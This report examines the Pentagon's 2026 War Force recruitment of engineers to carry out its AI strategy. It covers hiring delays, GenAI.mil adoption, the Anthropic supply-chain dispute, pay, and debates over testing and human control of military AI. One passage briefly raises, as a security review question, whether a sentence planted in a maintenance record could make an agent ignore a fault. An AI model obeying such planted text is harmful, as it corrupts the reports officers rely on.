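| March 2026 | Kupor | Several hundred candidates on the first lists |
| May 2026 | Hennecken | 300 to 500 people by the end of summer |

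Kupor's March target was never realistic. The Tech Force job announcement scheduled the agencies' interviews and selections to begin in April, so most of the hiring would have come after his deadline even if everything had gone to plan. The September date is a fairer test, but the program missed that too. In mid-November it had about 500 engineers, half of the first cohort, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

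The Pentagon's share of the early hires isn't clear. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, took part in a White House meeting where officials described work that Tech Force recruits were already doing, but OPM gave no numbers in its account of the meeting.

### Why agencies were slow

OPM tested thousands of applicants and sent out the first lists less than two months after the closing date. Most of the delay came afterwards, when agencies had to choose people from the lists and onboard them.

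One of the two reasons Kupor gave in his May interview with Nextgov/FCW was that agency personnel offices weren't used to hiring from a list that someone else had drawn up. In *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, a former official at the White House budget office describes agencies that didn't trust tests they hadn't run. Under OPM's guidance, an agency hiring from another agency's list also has to check that the original tests suit its job. That check easily turns into a second round of screening, which cancels out the time saved by sharing the list.

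Many managers never hear about the lists. OPM announces them to senior officials, and the news may not reach a manager who is already writing an advertisement for the same job. The software that managers use to start a new hire doesn't alert them to an existing list. Those who do find out may still need a coordinator's permission to see the names.

These problems are older than Tech Force, and agencies have sometimes overcome them. During the Biden administration's infrastructure program, OPM worked with seven agencies that hired about 5,000 people, and the Department of Agriculture hired 39 personnel specialists from a single list. FAS found that shared hiring worked best when senior officials kept pushing it. Tech Force had that support from Kupor, who promoted it in person, but its agencies still held their own interviews and made offers on their own timetables. FAS wanted them to interview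 on the same days, make offers within 48 hours, and commit to specific, funded jobs before OPM recruited anyone. Some of this should be easier for War Force, because most of its recruits are meant for one department, whose technology chief has promoted the campaign.

Kupor's other reason was confusion about the rules. Agencies filling jobs usually have to give priority to qualified people the government has laid off, and personnel officials weren't sure whether this applied to Tech Force. Kupor said it didn't, because of the legal authority OPM had used to set up the jobs. This let agencies move faster, but it also meant technologists laid off in 2025 got no priority for Tech Force jobs.

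In late May, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had only just reached the background-check stage, after spending time overhauling its hiring process, and had yet to do the checks. Its chief information officer, Eric Sidle, was impressed by the candidates and said he would hire 50 to 100 of them if he could. He didn't blame OPM for the delay, and said agency personnel offices were trying to fit Tech Force in among their other priorities. At the Pentagon, many recruits also need a security clearance, which takes longer than a background check.

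The evidence that money caused delays is weaker. In his memo of 2 June, Kupor named funding and agencies' limited capacity to bring recruits on board as possible causes of delay. But no official publicly named an agency that wanted Tech Force engineers and couldn't pay for them. An agency short of money may not ask for engineers, though, so budgets could have mattered more than officials publicly indicated.

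### How LawAI's warnings turned out

LawAI published its analysis soon after applications closed, before any agency had a list to hire from. In the first months, largely as LawAI had predicted, OPM's tests added relatively little time, and the main threat to the schedule was the agencies' own hiring and security checks. LawAI had also warned that agencies might struggle to find the money at short notice. Kupor's memo makes that plausible but doesn't show how often it happened.

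LawAI also worried that agencies would waste time competing for the same people, and that smaller and less well-known agencies would lose out. It suggested that OPM match candidates to agencies, much as American hospitals and new doctors are matched for training posts. Treasury's early recruiting looks a little like this problem. But in early June, when agencies had selected only about 200 people, OPM was still urging them to hire from lists with hundreds of names. Too little hiring was a bigger problem than too much competition, at least for software engineers in general, though agencies may still have competed for the best few.

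LawAI expected the conflict-of-interest question about stock to deter senior managers most, because they have the most to lose. The Justice Department settled that question in March, but few managers were arriving even in late May, so stock was evidently not the only obstacle. Hennecken told FedScoop that more than 15 were in the pipeline and that the next step was to find the right agency for each of them.

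In June it was too early to test LawAI's comparison with the Presidential Management Fellows, about half of whom never found a federal job. The roughly 200 people hired by late May equaled 28% of the 717 candidates on the lists in mid-April, but agencies could keep hiring from those lists for up to a year. However, the job announcement warned that anyone who turned down an offer, or didn't reply when an agency contacted them, might not get another.

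### NASA Force

OPM had already made a version of Tech Force for NASA before it announced War Force. On 3 March 2026 the two agencies launched NASA Force, which OPM called a "dedicated talent track" within Tech Force. It offers aerospace, software and systems engineers terms of about two years. SpacePolicyOnline's *Isaacman’s “NASA Force” Envisions Term-Limited Industry Positions in NASA* (2026) quotes NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying that the agency's core skills had "been eroded or lost over the years". He said he wanted to bring in thousands of people, some from contractors and some from industry on fixed terms.

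The timing drew the same criticism that War Force later did. Bloomberg Government's *NASA Starts Recruiting Drive After Cutting Workforce in 2025* (2026) pointed out that NASA had prompted thousands of employees to leave less than a year earlier. Isaacman could say that the agency had been losing the skills for much longer.

NASA had a clearer need for its own campaign than the Pentagon did. The Tech Force lists held software engineers, data specialists and project managers, so NASA had to recruit spacecraft designers separately, while the Pentagon could find software engineers on the lists.

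## January 2026: the AI strategy the recruits are hired to carry out

Hegseth signed the AI Acceleration Strategy on 9 January 2026, almost six months before the War Force campaign began. Many of the War Force engineers are to help carry it out. The strategy is a six-page memorandum to the Pentagon's leaders and senior commanders, with a classified annex (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" military. He wanted staff to ask how they would have designed a procedure if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild it that way instead of just adding AI to the existing version. That work takes someone who understands both the software and the procedure, which fairly describes a forward-deployed engineer, though Hegseth didn't use the term.

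### The seven lead projects

Hegseth named seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and wanted a single leader to be accountable for each. The leaders had to report progress monthly and show a first version to its intended users within six months, by 9 July 2026.

Three projects are for combat:

- **Swarm Forge** is a competition that pairs elite combat units with technology developers. They look for new ways of fighting with AI, and against enemies who have it, then test the ideas and spread the ones that work.
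- **Agent Network** develops AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. They are to help commanders plan and manage battles, from the design of a campaign to the "kill chain", the sequence that runs from finding a target to attacking it.
- **Ender's Foundry** builds simulations for preparing against opponents that use AI. It should also pass lessons quickly between the people who write the simulations and the forces in the field.

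Two are for intelligence:

- **Open Arsenal** aims to shorten the time between learning something about foreign technology and building a weapon that makes use of it. Hegseth wanted this to take "hours not years".
- **Project Grant** concerns deterrence, which Hegseth wanted to turn from "static postures" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". That is too vague to tell what the project will build. It may be software for choosing moves that discourage an opponent and measuring whether they worked.

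The last two are for office work:

- **GenAI.mil** is a website that gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Hegseth wanted it to work at every level of classification.
- **Enterprise Agents** is to produce a standard method for building agents that handle office procedures, and for putting them into use quickly and securely.

War Force recruits seem most likely to do work like the last two. Defense One listed their duties as using frontier AI and machine learning, automating tasks and spreading new software tools, and didn't list building weapons.

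Hegseth also gave every military department, combatant command, defense agency and field activity 30 days to name at least three more projects to follow the first seven. The Pentagon has three military departments, 11 combatant commands and more than two dozen agencies and field activities. If they all complied, they named over 100 projects, which helps explain why the department wants to hire hundreds of engineers.

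### New models, shared data and fewer obstacles

Under the strategy, CDAO must arrange with AI companies to put their latest models into military use within 30 days of public release. Officials who buy models must treat this as a primary criterion. Hegseth reasoned that models improve too fast for the military to rely on ones that are "months or years old".

An engineer who wanted another office's records used to have to persuade that office to share them. Under the new data rules, CDAO can order the release of any Pentagon data to people who have the right clearance and a valid purpose, as long as security guidelines allow it. An office that refuses has seven days to justify itself to Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, who can fix the problem or take it to the deputy secretary. Each part of the department also had 30 days to hand over an up-to-date catalog of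 its data. The Pentagon had first ordered these catalogs in May 2021.

Hegseth called other obstacles "blockers", including slow security approvals, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that isn't set by law.

Hegseth told the whole department to use its special hiring and pay authorities, along with "novel talent programs" from OPM. Tech Force was then less than four weeks old. Each part of the department had 60 days to submit a plan for hiring and developing AI staff. War Force follows these orders only in part. It uses one special hiring authority, Schedule A, but advertises its jobs on the ordinary General Schedule pay scale. Hegseth also wanted the services to "attract and retain" talent, and a two-year job is better suited to attracting people than to retaining them.

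Hegseth expected the strategy itself to attract people. When he introduced Cameron Stanley, the new head of CDAO, and a team drawn partly from private companies, he said they would act "as a magnet" for others in technology, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

### What the Pentagon had delivered by late 2026

The clearest results come from GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025, a month before Hegseth signed the strategy. When the second Trump administration took office, about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI, mostly models the military had built. James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, told a conference that 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). About half a million of them,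 or one in six of the department's staff, used AI almost every day.

Other counts are hard to reconcile with Mazol's. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, described the 1.5 million people on the platform in June as "daily" users, which is three times the number Mazol gave three months later. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure that can't be right if only 1.7 million people had ever used the platform. But Mazol's 1.7 million may have been a total from the summer, since Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same number on 2 July. The platform added two popular models at the end of August, which could have brought in many new users.

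Staff had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents by April, though that count doesn't show how useful the agents were. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who uses the platform as saying in September, "I can't build agents." The official may have meant agents that work inside other systems, having also complained that GenAI.mil couldn't be used inside an email inbox and had no API, the connection that lets other software call on a model. The official, who was anonymous, estimated that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal subscription. Connecting models to the systems people already use is the sort of job a forward-deployed engineer could do.

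A GenAI.mil Task Force inside CDAO already does some of this. By the summer, it had begun streamlining procedures for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). In July, its members taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents.

The Pentagon has been slower to add new suppliers. When it opened GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini, officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) later reported that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July 2026. It went live on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). The 30-day rule counts from the release of a particular model, so this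 delay doesn't quite break it, and a company's updates should go faster once it has been through the approval process. But the rule can't help much when a supplier takes most of a year to get onto the platform.

Progress on the combat and intelligence projects is harder to judge from outside. Their leaders report to Michael and the deputy secretary, and some related work is in the classified annexes. The military was using AI in operations before the strategy. Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, picks out objects in images and video so that analysts know where to look. More than 100,000 people now use the Maven Smart System, Harper reported. Across the department, officials counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report on the responsible use of the technology.

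### Which companies' models the Pentagon may use

As of December 2026, the approved suppliers depend on the network.

| Where | What the Pentagon may use |
|---|---|
| GenAI.mil, for sensitive but unclassified work | Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok |
| Classified networks | AI from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI |

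The three GenAI.mil models have passed the Pentagon's security review for Impact Level 5, its highest category for unclassified data, Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). On 1 May the department announced agreements with the eight companies in the second row, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are for classified data. A signed agreement doesn't mean a model is available on every classified computer, and in September Mazol still described bringing frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks as future work.

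Anthropic's Claude is missing from both rows. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and Michael later said the department had come to rely on a single model. Anthropic wanted a guarantee that the military wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes. Hegseth had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, so an exception for Anthropic would have gone against the strategy.

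When the talks failed in early 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California threw out one designation as "unlawful retaliation", Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

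The remaining designation is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon work. It restricts use by both the military and contractors working for the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case. Even if Anthropic wins there, the Pentagon won't have to buy Claude on the company's terms.

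Michael said that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to other models and would move the rest that month. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael was defending the decision to drop Claude, so his claims aren't neutral evidence.

### What an embedded engineer would do

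In a hypothetical example, an engineer working on a project such as Enterprise Agents joins the logistics staff of an Army headquarters. Every morning, four officers there spend two hours on a report about which brigades could move that day. They copy vehicle faults from one system, fuel stocks from another and spare parts from a third. The engineer's job is to build an agent that writes the first draft.

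The finished report is secret, even though much of the information in it isn't, because it shows which brigades can't move. That would help an enemy far more than a list of broken trucks. The agent therefore has to run on a classified network.

She starts by connecting a model to the data, which doesn't require retraining it. She writes software that fetches the morning's records, gives them to the model with instructions, and makes it cite a record for each statement so that an officer can check it. She needs permission from the three offices that own the records. If the fuel office refuses, CDAO can step in under the seven-day rule. That won't help if the system she needs is missing from the catalog, or if two systems use different numbers for the same truck and the person who knew why has left.

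Classification can also delay a recruit, who can't work with secret material until her own clearance comes through. Some records may be classified at a higher level than they need, and few people want to be responsible for lowering it. In October 2026 the Pentagon began a pilot program to use AI to manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The memo behind the program described the existing procedures as a danger to the department's mission.

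Next she needs an authorization to operate, a senior official's signed acceptance of the security risks of running a system. She has to document where the data goes, who can log in and what happens if something breaks. Security staff will also want to know whether someone could make the model ignore a fault by planting a sentence in a maintenance record. An official who signs gets little credit if the agent works and much of the blame if it leaks secrets, so it is tempting to ask for another review. Hegseth wanted offices to accept each other's authorizations, which could save her a lot of time if another headquarters already runs something similar, but not if her agent is the first of its kind or the model she wants isn't on the secret network yet.

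Then she tests it. She could run the agent on the records from 60 past mornings and compare its drafts with the reports the officers wrote. A single accuracy score would be misleading here. Say the headquarters has 400 vehicles, of which 20 are broken down, and the agent gets 98% of them right:

400 × 2% = 8 errors

If all eight errors are broken vehicles that the agent lists as ready, it has missed 8 of the 20 breakdowns, or 40%, so she has to count these errors separately. The old reports may also be wrong. In that case someone has to find out which trucks actually ran, and the officers who could do this are the busy people she was sent to help.

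The 30-day rule means more testing for the engineer. A new model may write better drafts on average and still make mistakes the old one didn't, so she should repeat the test with every update. With a new model every month, that would be about 24 tests in a two-year term. A sensible engineer would automate the test early, but she would need her superiors to give her time to build something the officers will never see.

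The officers also need training, especially in what the agent tends to get wrong. Some may ignore the agent. Others may come to trust it too much, since people check the hundredth good draft less carefully than the first. Military staff change posts often, so she or someone else has to keep repeating the training. Pressure from superiors can get people to use the agent without showing that it helps. One official told Vincent about refusing to look at any work that staff hadn't run through AI at least once. Hegseth tied future funding to how much people use a system and to its effect on the mission, and use is much easier to measure.

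The agent needs continual maintenance. If the fuel office renames a column in its database, the agent may stop working or, worse, keep running with the wrong numbers. If the Pentagon bans the model's supplier, as it did with Anthropic, the engineer has to move the agent to another company's model and test it again. Hegseth's strategy requires systems with replaceable parts, which would make the switch easier.

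Computing power is also limited. "We don't have the capacity," Stanley said at the September conference. He wanted the department to choose models the right size for the job, so a recruit may have to use a smaller one than she would like.

Hegseth's orders help most with the first two steps, where another office can refuse or delay. Testing, training and maintenance depend on enough skilled people with enough time, which is a good reason to hire the engineers.

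### Testing and human control

The main objection to the strategy is that small teams under orders to move fast may put AI into use before anyone has tested it properly, or in ways that leave people with little real control. Critics can cite Hegseth himself, who listed testing among the things that can block progress and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

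The Pentagon's main rule on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve every shot, but most new weapons that would choose and attack targets by themselves need realistic testing, plus approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Exceptions include some human-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming attacks.

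The directive covers weapons, so software that only advises a person generally falls outside its special reviews. If a program suggested 80 targets an hour to an officer who had to approve each one, the officer would have 45 seconds per target. The officer would formally be in control but might do little more than accept the program's suggestions. Of the seven projects, Agent Network seems the most likely to raise this problem because its scope includes the kill chain, while the logistics agent doesn't raise it.

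The directive is also department policy, not law. Hegseth didn't mention it in the strategy, but the Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that aren't set by law. Read literally, that power could extend to the directive, though using it this way would be drastic.

Operational testing, in which ordinary troops try a system under realistic conditions, has firmer legal protection. Congress requires it for major weapons programs before full production, and in 1983 it created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee the tests and report the results. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered that office to shrink from 94 people to about 45 and to stop using contractors. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work there. The armed services still have their own testers, but an office half the size can't watch as many programs as closely. The cut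 matters more for a drone program than for an office tool, since the office never oversaw most small software projects.

The main safeguard for everyday tools is a set of policies the Pentagon calls Responsible AI, which CDAO oversees. GAO found several weaknesses in it. CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorized Responsible AI posts by February 2026, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council through which different parts of the department share problems and solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that working together would have eased difficulties they had during those months.

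GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

This is good evidence that oversight was weak, but it doesn't show that the strategy weakened it. The council stopped meeting more than a year before Hegseth signed the memorandum, and CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. Ten projects are also a small sample of 378. The more lasting problem may be that CDAO's duties conflict. It oversees responsible use, but it must also report to the deputy secretary every month on how quickly the seven projects put AI into service.

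Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Pentagon on 2 July 2026 that the department had expanded its use of AI, including in the war with Iran, while releasing "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Even good testing by a small team would not give Congress a way to find out how the military uses a tool.

The department argues that moving slowly is the bigger danger. Hegseth described military AI as a race in which a force that waits for perfect systems may face an enemy that did not wait. Graham reported that Stanley made a similar argument about calls to slow AI development in general, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Hegseth also sees use in the field as a form of testing, and wants operators to try new tools early and send back feedback "within days not years".

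Testing in the field works well for something like the logistics report, because an officer who finds a mistake can tell the engineer the same morning, and the mistake usually does little harm. It works badly for errors that are rare, or that nobody notices until people have died, and these are the errors that critics worry about when AI is used in combat. The case for speed is therefore much stronger for the office projects than for Agent Network.

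The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and meeting schedule and to deal with the staff shortage in Responsible AI. In February, Responsible AI was short seven people, a small number compared with the hundreds of engineers the department was about to advertise for.

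## 30 June 2026: the announcement and what it promised

OPM and the Pentagon announced War Force in a seven-paragraph joint release, two paragraphs of which were statements by officials. Kupor said that the country's safety depended on bringing the best engineers into important government work, and that War Force built on Tech Force's "momentum". OPM also wrote of Tech Force's "success". The latest public count, then about five weeks old, was roughly 200 people hired but only about ten at work.

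Emil Michael called the campaign "a call to action for patriotic forward-deployed engineers". He said that carrying out the AI strategy and modernizing the department would take the country's best talent. Michael, a former chief business officer at Uber, oversees CDAO among other offices. He had been making a similar pitch since at least January, when he appeared on the technology podcast No Priors (*AI and the Future of Warfare*, 2026) and talked about Tech Force and recruiting people with a "fixer-builder" mentality.

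On launch day, his office also posted on X that the engineers would serve "a tour of duty" and "proliferate AI across the Joint Force" (Hoge, 2026, *Pentagon Announces New 'War Force,' but Recruits Will Be Pounding Keyboards*). "Tour of duty" is a military term, but the jobs are legally temporary civil service positions.

### Hundreds of applicants or hundreds of engineers

Nearly every report on the launch used the word "hundreds", some for applicants and others for hires. In the release, OPM described a campaign to attract "hundreds of highly qualified applicants". The same day, a defense official told Breaking Defense that the plan was to hire hundreds, in addition to Tech Force's 1,000. DefenseScoop also reported the hiring goal but attributed it to the release, which doesn't contain one. MeriTalk, like OPM, used "hundreds" for applicants.

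The gap between the two goals is large. The number of people on the first three Tech Force lists was about 7% of the number who had applied by March. If 500 people applied to War Force and passed at that rate, the Pentagon would have 35 engineers to choose from. To hire 300, OPM would need about 4,300 applicants, even if everyone who passed got an offer and accepted it.

OPM may have used "highly qualified" to mean people who had already passed its tests. That would bring the two goals closer together, though the Pentagon would still have to hire most of the people on the list.

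The hiring goal is more useful for judging the campaign than the number of applicants, because only people who are hired will write software for the military. But an anonymous official gave that goal, and neither Kupor nor Michael repeated it in the release, so missing it would not break a promise either man made there.

Counting the hires may also be difficult. The job announcement on USAJOBS presents the job as part of Tech Force and doesn't contain the name War Force, although CDAO displayed a War Force poster beside the same job on its careers page. Officials could easily count one engineer toward both the Tech Force and War Force targets, even though the official said the two were separate.

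### Young recruits and a taste of policymaking

Accounts of the campaign differed on whom the Pentagon wanted to recruit. Defense One wrote that it wanted "hundreds of young programmers", while ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, wrote that it wanted "experienced software engineers". OPM itself used the word "exceptional", which fits either description.

The idea that the recruits would be young comes from Tech Force, which Kupor had presented as a way to bring in early-career engineers. In *Generating Alpha at OPM*, an essay on the program's design, Hennecken explains the choice partly by pay. Government salaries fall furthest behind company salaries later in a career, so a dollar of salary goes further in recruiting people just starting out.

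OPM required no degree for the War Force job. It also set no age limit, which is unsurprising because federal law generally forbids employers to turn people away for being 40 or older. The skill requirements are more informative. According to USAJOBS, successful applicants should need "little to no guidance" in considerably difficult situations, and their duties might include reviewing other engineers' designs and code. A very good engineer two years out of college could do that, but most engineers at that stage still have their own code reviewed by someone senior.

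Hennecken's answer is that the government should pay people at GS-14 if they can work at that level, "independent of whether you have 10+ years of work experience". He considers years served a poor substitute for testing what people can do. On that view, OPM wanted skilled engineers and reasonably expected many of them to be young, but being young wasn't a condition of the job.

Defense One also wrote that recruits would get access to "policymaking and national-scale impact". On USAJOBS, OPM offered only "exposure" to policymaking, in a paragraph about the Tech Force fellowship in general. The examples that follow are talks with chief executives, networking events and coding courses, none of which involves making policy. Defense One quoted the whole passage further down its article.

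The sample duties come a little closer to policymaking, since they include interagency working groups and planning sessions. An engineer there might have some say in how agencies choose or connect their computer systems. That is far from helping to decide when the military may use AI in combat, which an outsider might take "policymaking" at the Pentagon to mean. The preference CDAO expressed in its pitch for working software over "policy decks" would also have discouraged applicants who hoped to write policy.

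### Where the engineers would work

The boldest promise in the release was that engineers would "embed down to the unit level across the department". Michael's office went further on X, saying they would embed "everywhere". The official who spoke to Breaking Defense added "in some cases", and ClearanceJobs wrote only that engineers "may" work alongside operational units.

The job announcement gives less support than any of these statements to the promise of work beside soldiers. OPM wrote on USAJOBS that most positions were in the Washington area and that specific locations elsewhere were "not known at the time". It didn't mention military units. Applicants could say where they would like to live, but OPM warned that this guaranteed nothing. The job didn't allow remote work or telework, according to *Pentagon campaign seeks engineers for defense AI and software modernization*.

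Engineers based in Washington could work with nearby military units, such as those at Fort Belvoir in Virginia and Joint Base Andrews in Maryland, or travel to units elsewhere. But the Army's active-duty combat divisions are all hundreds of miles away, and an engineer who flew in twice a month wouldn't be embedded in the way OPM described.

If the Pentagon hired 300 engineers and placed a fifth of them outside Washington, that would be 60 people for a military with thousands of units. Most units would never meet a War Force engineer, so the official's "in some cases" is the most believable version of the promise. It could still be worth keeping, since a tool that works well for one maintenance unit may suit others.

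### Conflicting and missing details

OPM and the Pentagon didn't get all their facts to match.

| Detail | OPM's release | USAJOBS |
|---|---|---|
| Closing date | 10 July 2026 | 17 July 2026 |
| Who may apply | US citizens | US citizens and nationals |
| Security clearance | Eligible for Secret or Top Secret | Only if the hiring agency requires one |

The most important discrepancy was the closing date. The release gave 10 July, but the job announcement gave 17 July, and that is the date that counts because people applied through the announcement. DefenseScoop reported 17 July on the day of the launch, so the conflict probably existed from the start. Terrill also used the later date. OPM's page still had 10 July, and at least one critic of the campaign repeated it. Anyone who trusted the release would have thought they had ten days to apply instead of 17, with the Independence Day weekend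 in the middle, and might have given up a week too early.

The other differences affect fewer people. "Nationals" are mostly people from American Samoa, who owe allegiance to the United States but aren't citizens by birth. The looser rule on clearances makes sense because civilian agencies could also use the announcement, and many of their jobs don't involve secrets.

Breaking Defense noted that specifics were "still sparse". The release didn't give a budget, an exact number of jobs, the units that would receive engineers or any measure of success.

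There may not have been a separate budget to disclose. Hennecken describes it as a strength of Tech Force that agencies do the hiring, because the program can then draw on "the budget of every single agency". At the lowest advertised salary, 300 engineers would cost the Pentagon about $38 million a year before benefits:

300 × $125,776 = $37,732,800

That is a trivial sum for the department. But if dozens of offices each pay for a few engineers, Congress and outsiders would find the cost hard to trace.

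Hennecken also argues that this arrangement makes agencies accountable, since the office that chooses an engineer must find good work for her and manage her performance. The argument is persuasive for a single hire but weaker for the whole campaign, because each Pentagon office answers only for its own engineers. Someone would need to be responsible for the total, and the release didn't name that person.

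OPM promised "tangible results" and "a more lethal United States military" but didn't explain how to tell whether it had achieved either. The only goal in the release that anyone can check is "hundreds of applicants", which is easy to meet because the program had already drawn about 10,000 applications. OPM could have set a date by which 200 engineers would be at work, or promised to check how many of their tools units still used a year after the engineers left.

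### First reactions

The defense press mostly reported the launch with little praise or criticism. Terrill, among the more skeptical, contrasted the campaign with the nearly 11% fall in the Pentagon's civilian workforce, and its "long-term goals" with the two-year limit on the job. Michael had talked about military dominance "for generations to come". Two-year jobs could serve a long-term goal if new engineers keep replacing those who leave, but the release covered a single round of recruiting.

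Supporters said little about how War Force would work. Hoge, writing for the conservative site RedState, saw it as a way to stay ahead in an AI arms race, joked that recruits would carry slide rules instead of rifles, and thought they could make a "decent pile of change". ClearanceJobs, which serves people with security clearances, welcomed War Force as an investment in technical recruiting and expected the jobs to appeal to that audience.

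Katerina Canyon, who runs a group opposed to militarization, called the launch "a warning sign" in the Peace Economy Project's *Military AI Is Getting a New Recruitment Pipeline*. She agreed the government should hire good engineers, but wanted them to work on things like hospitals, disaster response and public benefits. She also thought the name War Force was meant to make military AI look prestigious and patriotic.

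Canyon somewhat overstated the choice between military and civilian work. Tech Force was recruiting for civilian agencies at the same time, and those agencies could also hire from the War Force list. But her complaint about priorities has some merit, because the Pentagon was getting its own campaign to recruit engineers beyond those it could already hire through Tech Force, while a housing or health agency had to compete for people from the general lists.

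She had a stronger case when she asked what the engineers would build, whether their work would come close to the kill chain, who would audit it and which uses were off limits. Michael had tied the recruits to a strategy that covers both office assistants and software for planning attacks, and the release didn't rule out either kind of work. The duties on USAJOBS don't mention weapons and are general enough to cover almost any software. Still, a job advertisement would be an odd place to set out the rules for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon has some of those rules elsewhere.

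Canyon also warned that military tools tend to spread to policing, border surveillance and immigration enforcement. She gave no examples, and neither the release nor the job announcement mentions domestic uses. The Peace Economy Project wanted Congress to demand "transparency, oversight, and enforceable limits" before the government builds more programs like this.

The trade site DevOps.com covered the campaign from a software engineer's point of view and focused more on the routine work. Its article, *Pentagon campaign seeks engineers for defense AI and software modernization*, pointed out that much of defense AI depends on the systems around the model, such as repeatable tests, security controls and the tools for releasing updates. The sample duties on USAJOBS include much of this work. An engineer who applies because of the words "frontier AI" might spend much of her term getting an old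 system to accept a new release without breaking. That may be what the Pentagon needs most, though Michael gave little hint of it in his call to patriots.

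## July 2026: pay, length of service and selection

Applications for War Force jobs were due by 17 July 2026. The advertised salary was $125,776 to $197,200 a year, MeriTalk reported, and most recruits would earn something in between. The lower figure is the starting GS-14 rate in parts of the country without their own pay area, and the upper figure is the legal ceiling on General Schedule salaries.

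Most of the posts are in Washington, where GS-14 pay runs from $143,913 to $187,093 in ten steps, according to OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*. New federal employees usually start at step 1 and move to step 2 after a year of acceptable work. A Washington recruit who did so would earn this much over two years, before any general pay raise:

$143,913 + $148,711 = $292,624

Some recruits could earn more, because agencies can start an unusually well-qualified person at a higher step, and some may offer recruitment or relocation payments. In May, Nextgov/FCW reported that Tech Force recruits would earn $150,000 to $200,000. In Washington, a GS-14 employee must be at step 3 to reach the bottom of that range, so either agencies were planning to use the higher steps or the range was approximate.

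| Job | Annual pay |
|---|---:|
| Digital Corps fellow, Washington, starting | $86,000 |
| War Force engineer, Washington, GS-14 step 1 | $143,913 |
| Software engineer at a company, median advertised | about $145,000 |
| Forward-deployed engineer at a company, median advertised | over $188,000 |

A War Force engineer's starting pay would be 67% higher than a Digital Corps fellow's. The fellow starts five grades lower, but the Digital Corps aims to move fellows into permanent jobs and promote them along the way.

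Fore reported the company figures for 2026. The Pentagon roughly matches the median for ordinary software engineers, but its starting salary is at least $44,000 below the median for the job it is advertising. Even the top GS-14 step in Washington falls slightly short of that median, and many technology companies add stock. But the medians cover people at all stages of their careers. $143,913 may be a very good offer for an engineer two years out of college, while someone with ten years of experience would probably be taking a pay cut.

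### The effect on colleagues' morale

The person familiar with Tech Force who brought up morale told Nextgov/FCW that the résumés came from people ranging from recent graduates to engineers with a few years of experience.

The pay table shows why existing staff might resent new War Force engineers. A hypothetical database administrator at GS-12, step 5, earns $116,071 in Washington, $27,842 less than a new War Force engineer, even though she has kept a logistics system running for eight years and the engineer will ask her how it works. If she were promoted to GS-13, she would have to reach step 7 to earn more than the engineer, which normally takes nine years from step 1.

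Tech Force's side replies that the government has to compete with companies and that pay should follow ability. Both points are reasonable, but they also apply to the database administrator. If companies would pay her more, the Pentagon could lose her for the same reason it struggles to hire the newcomer.

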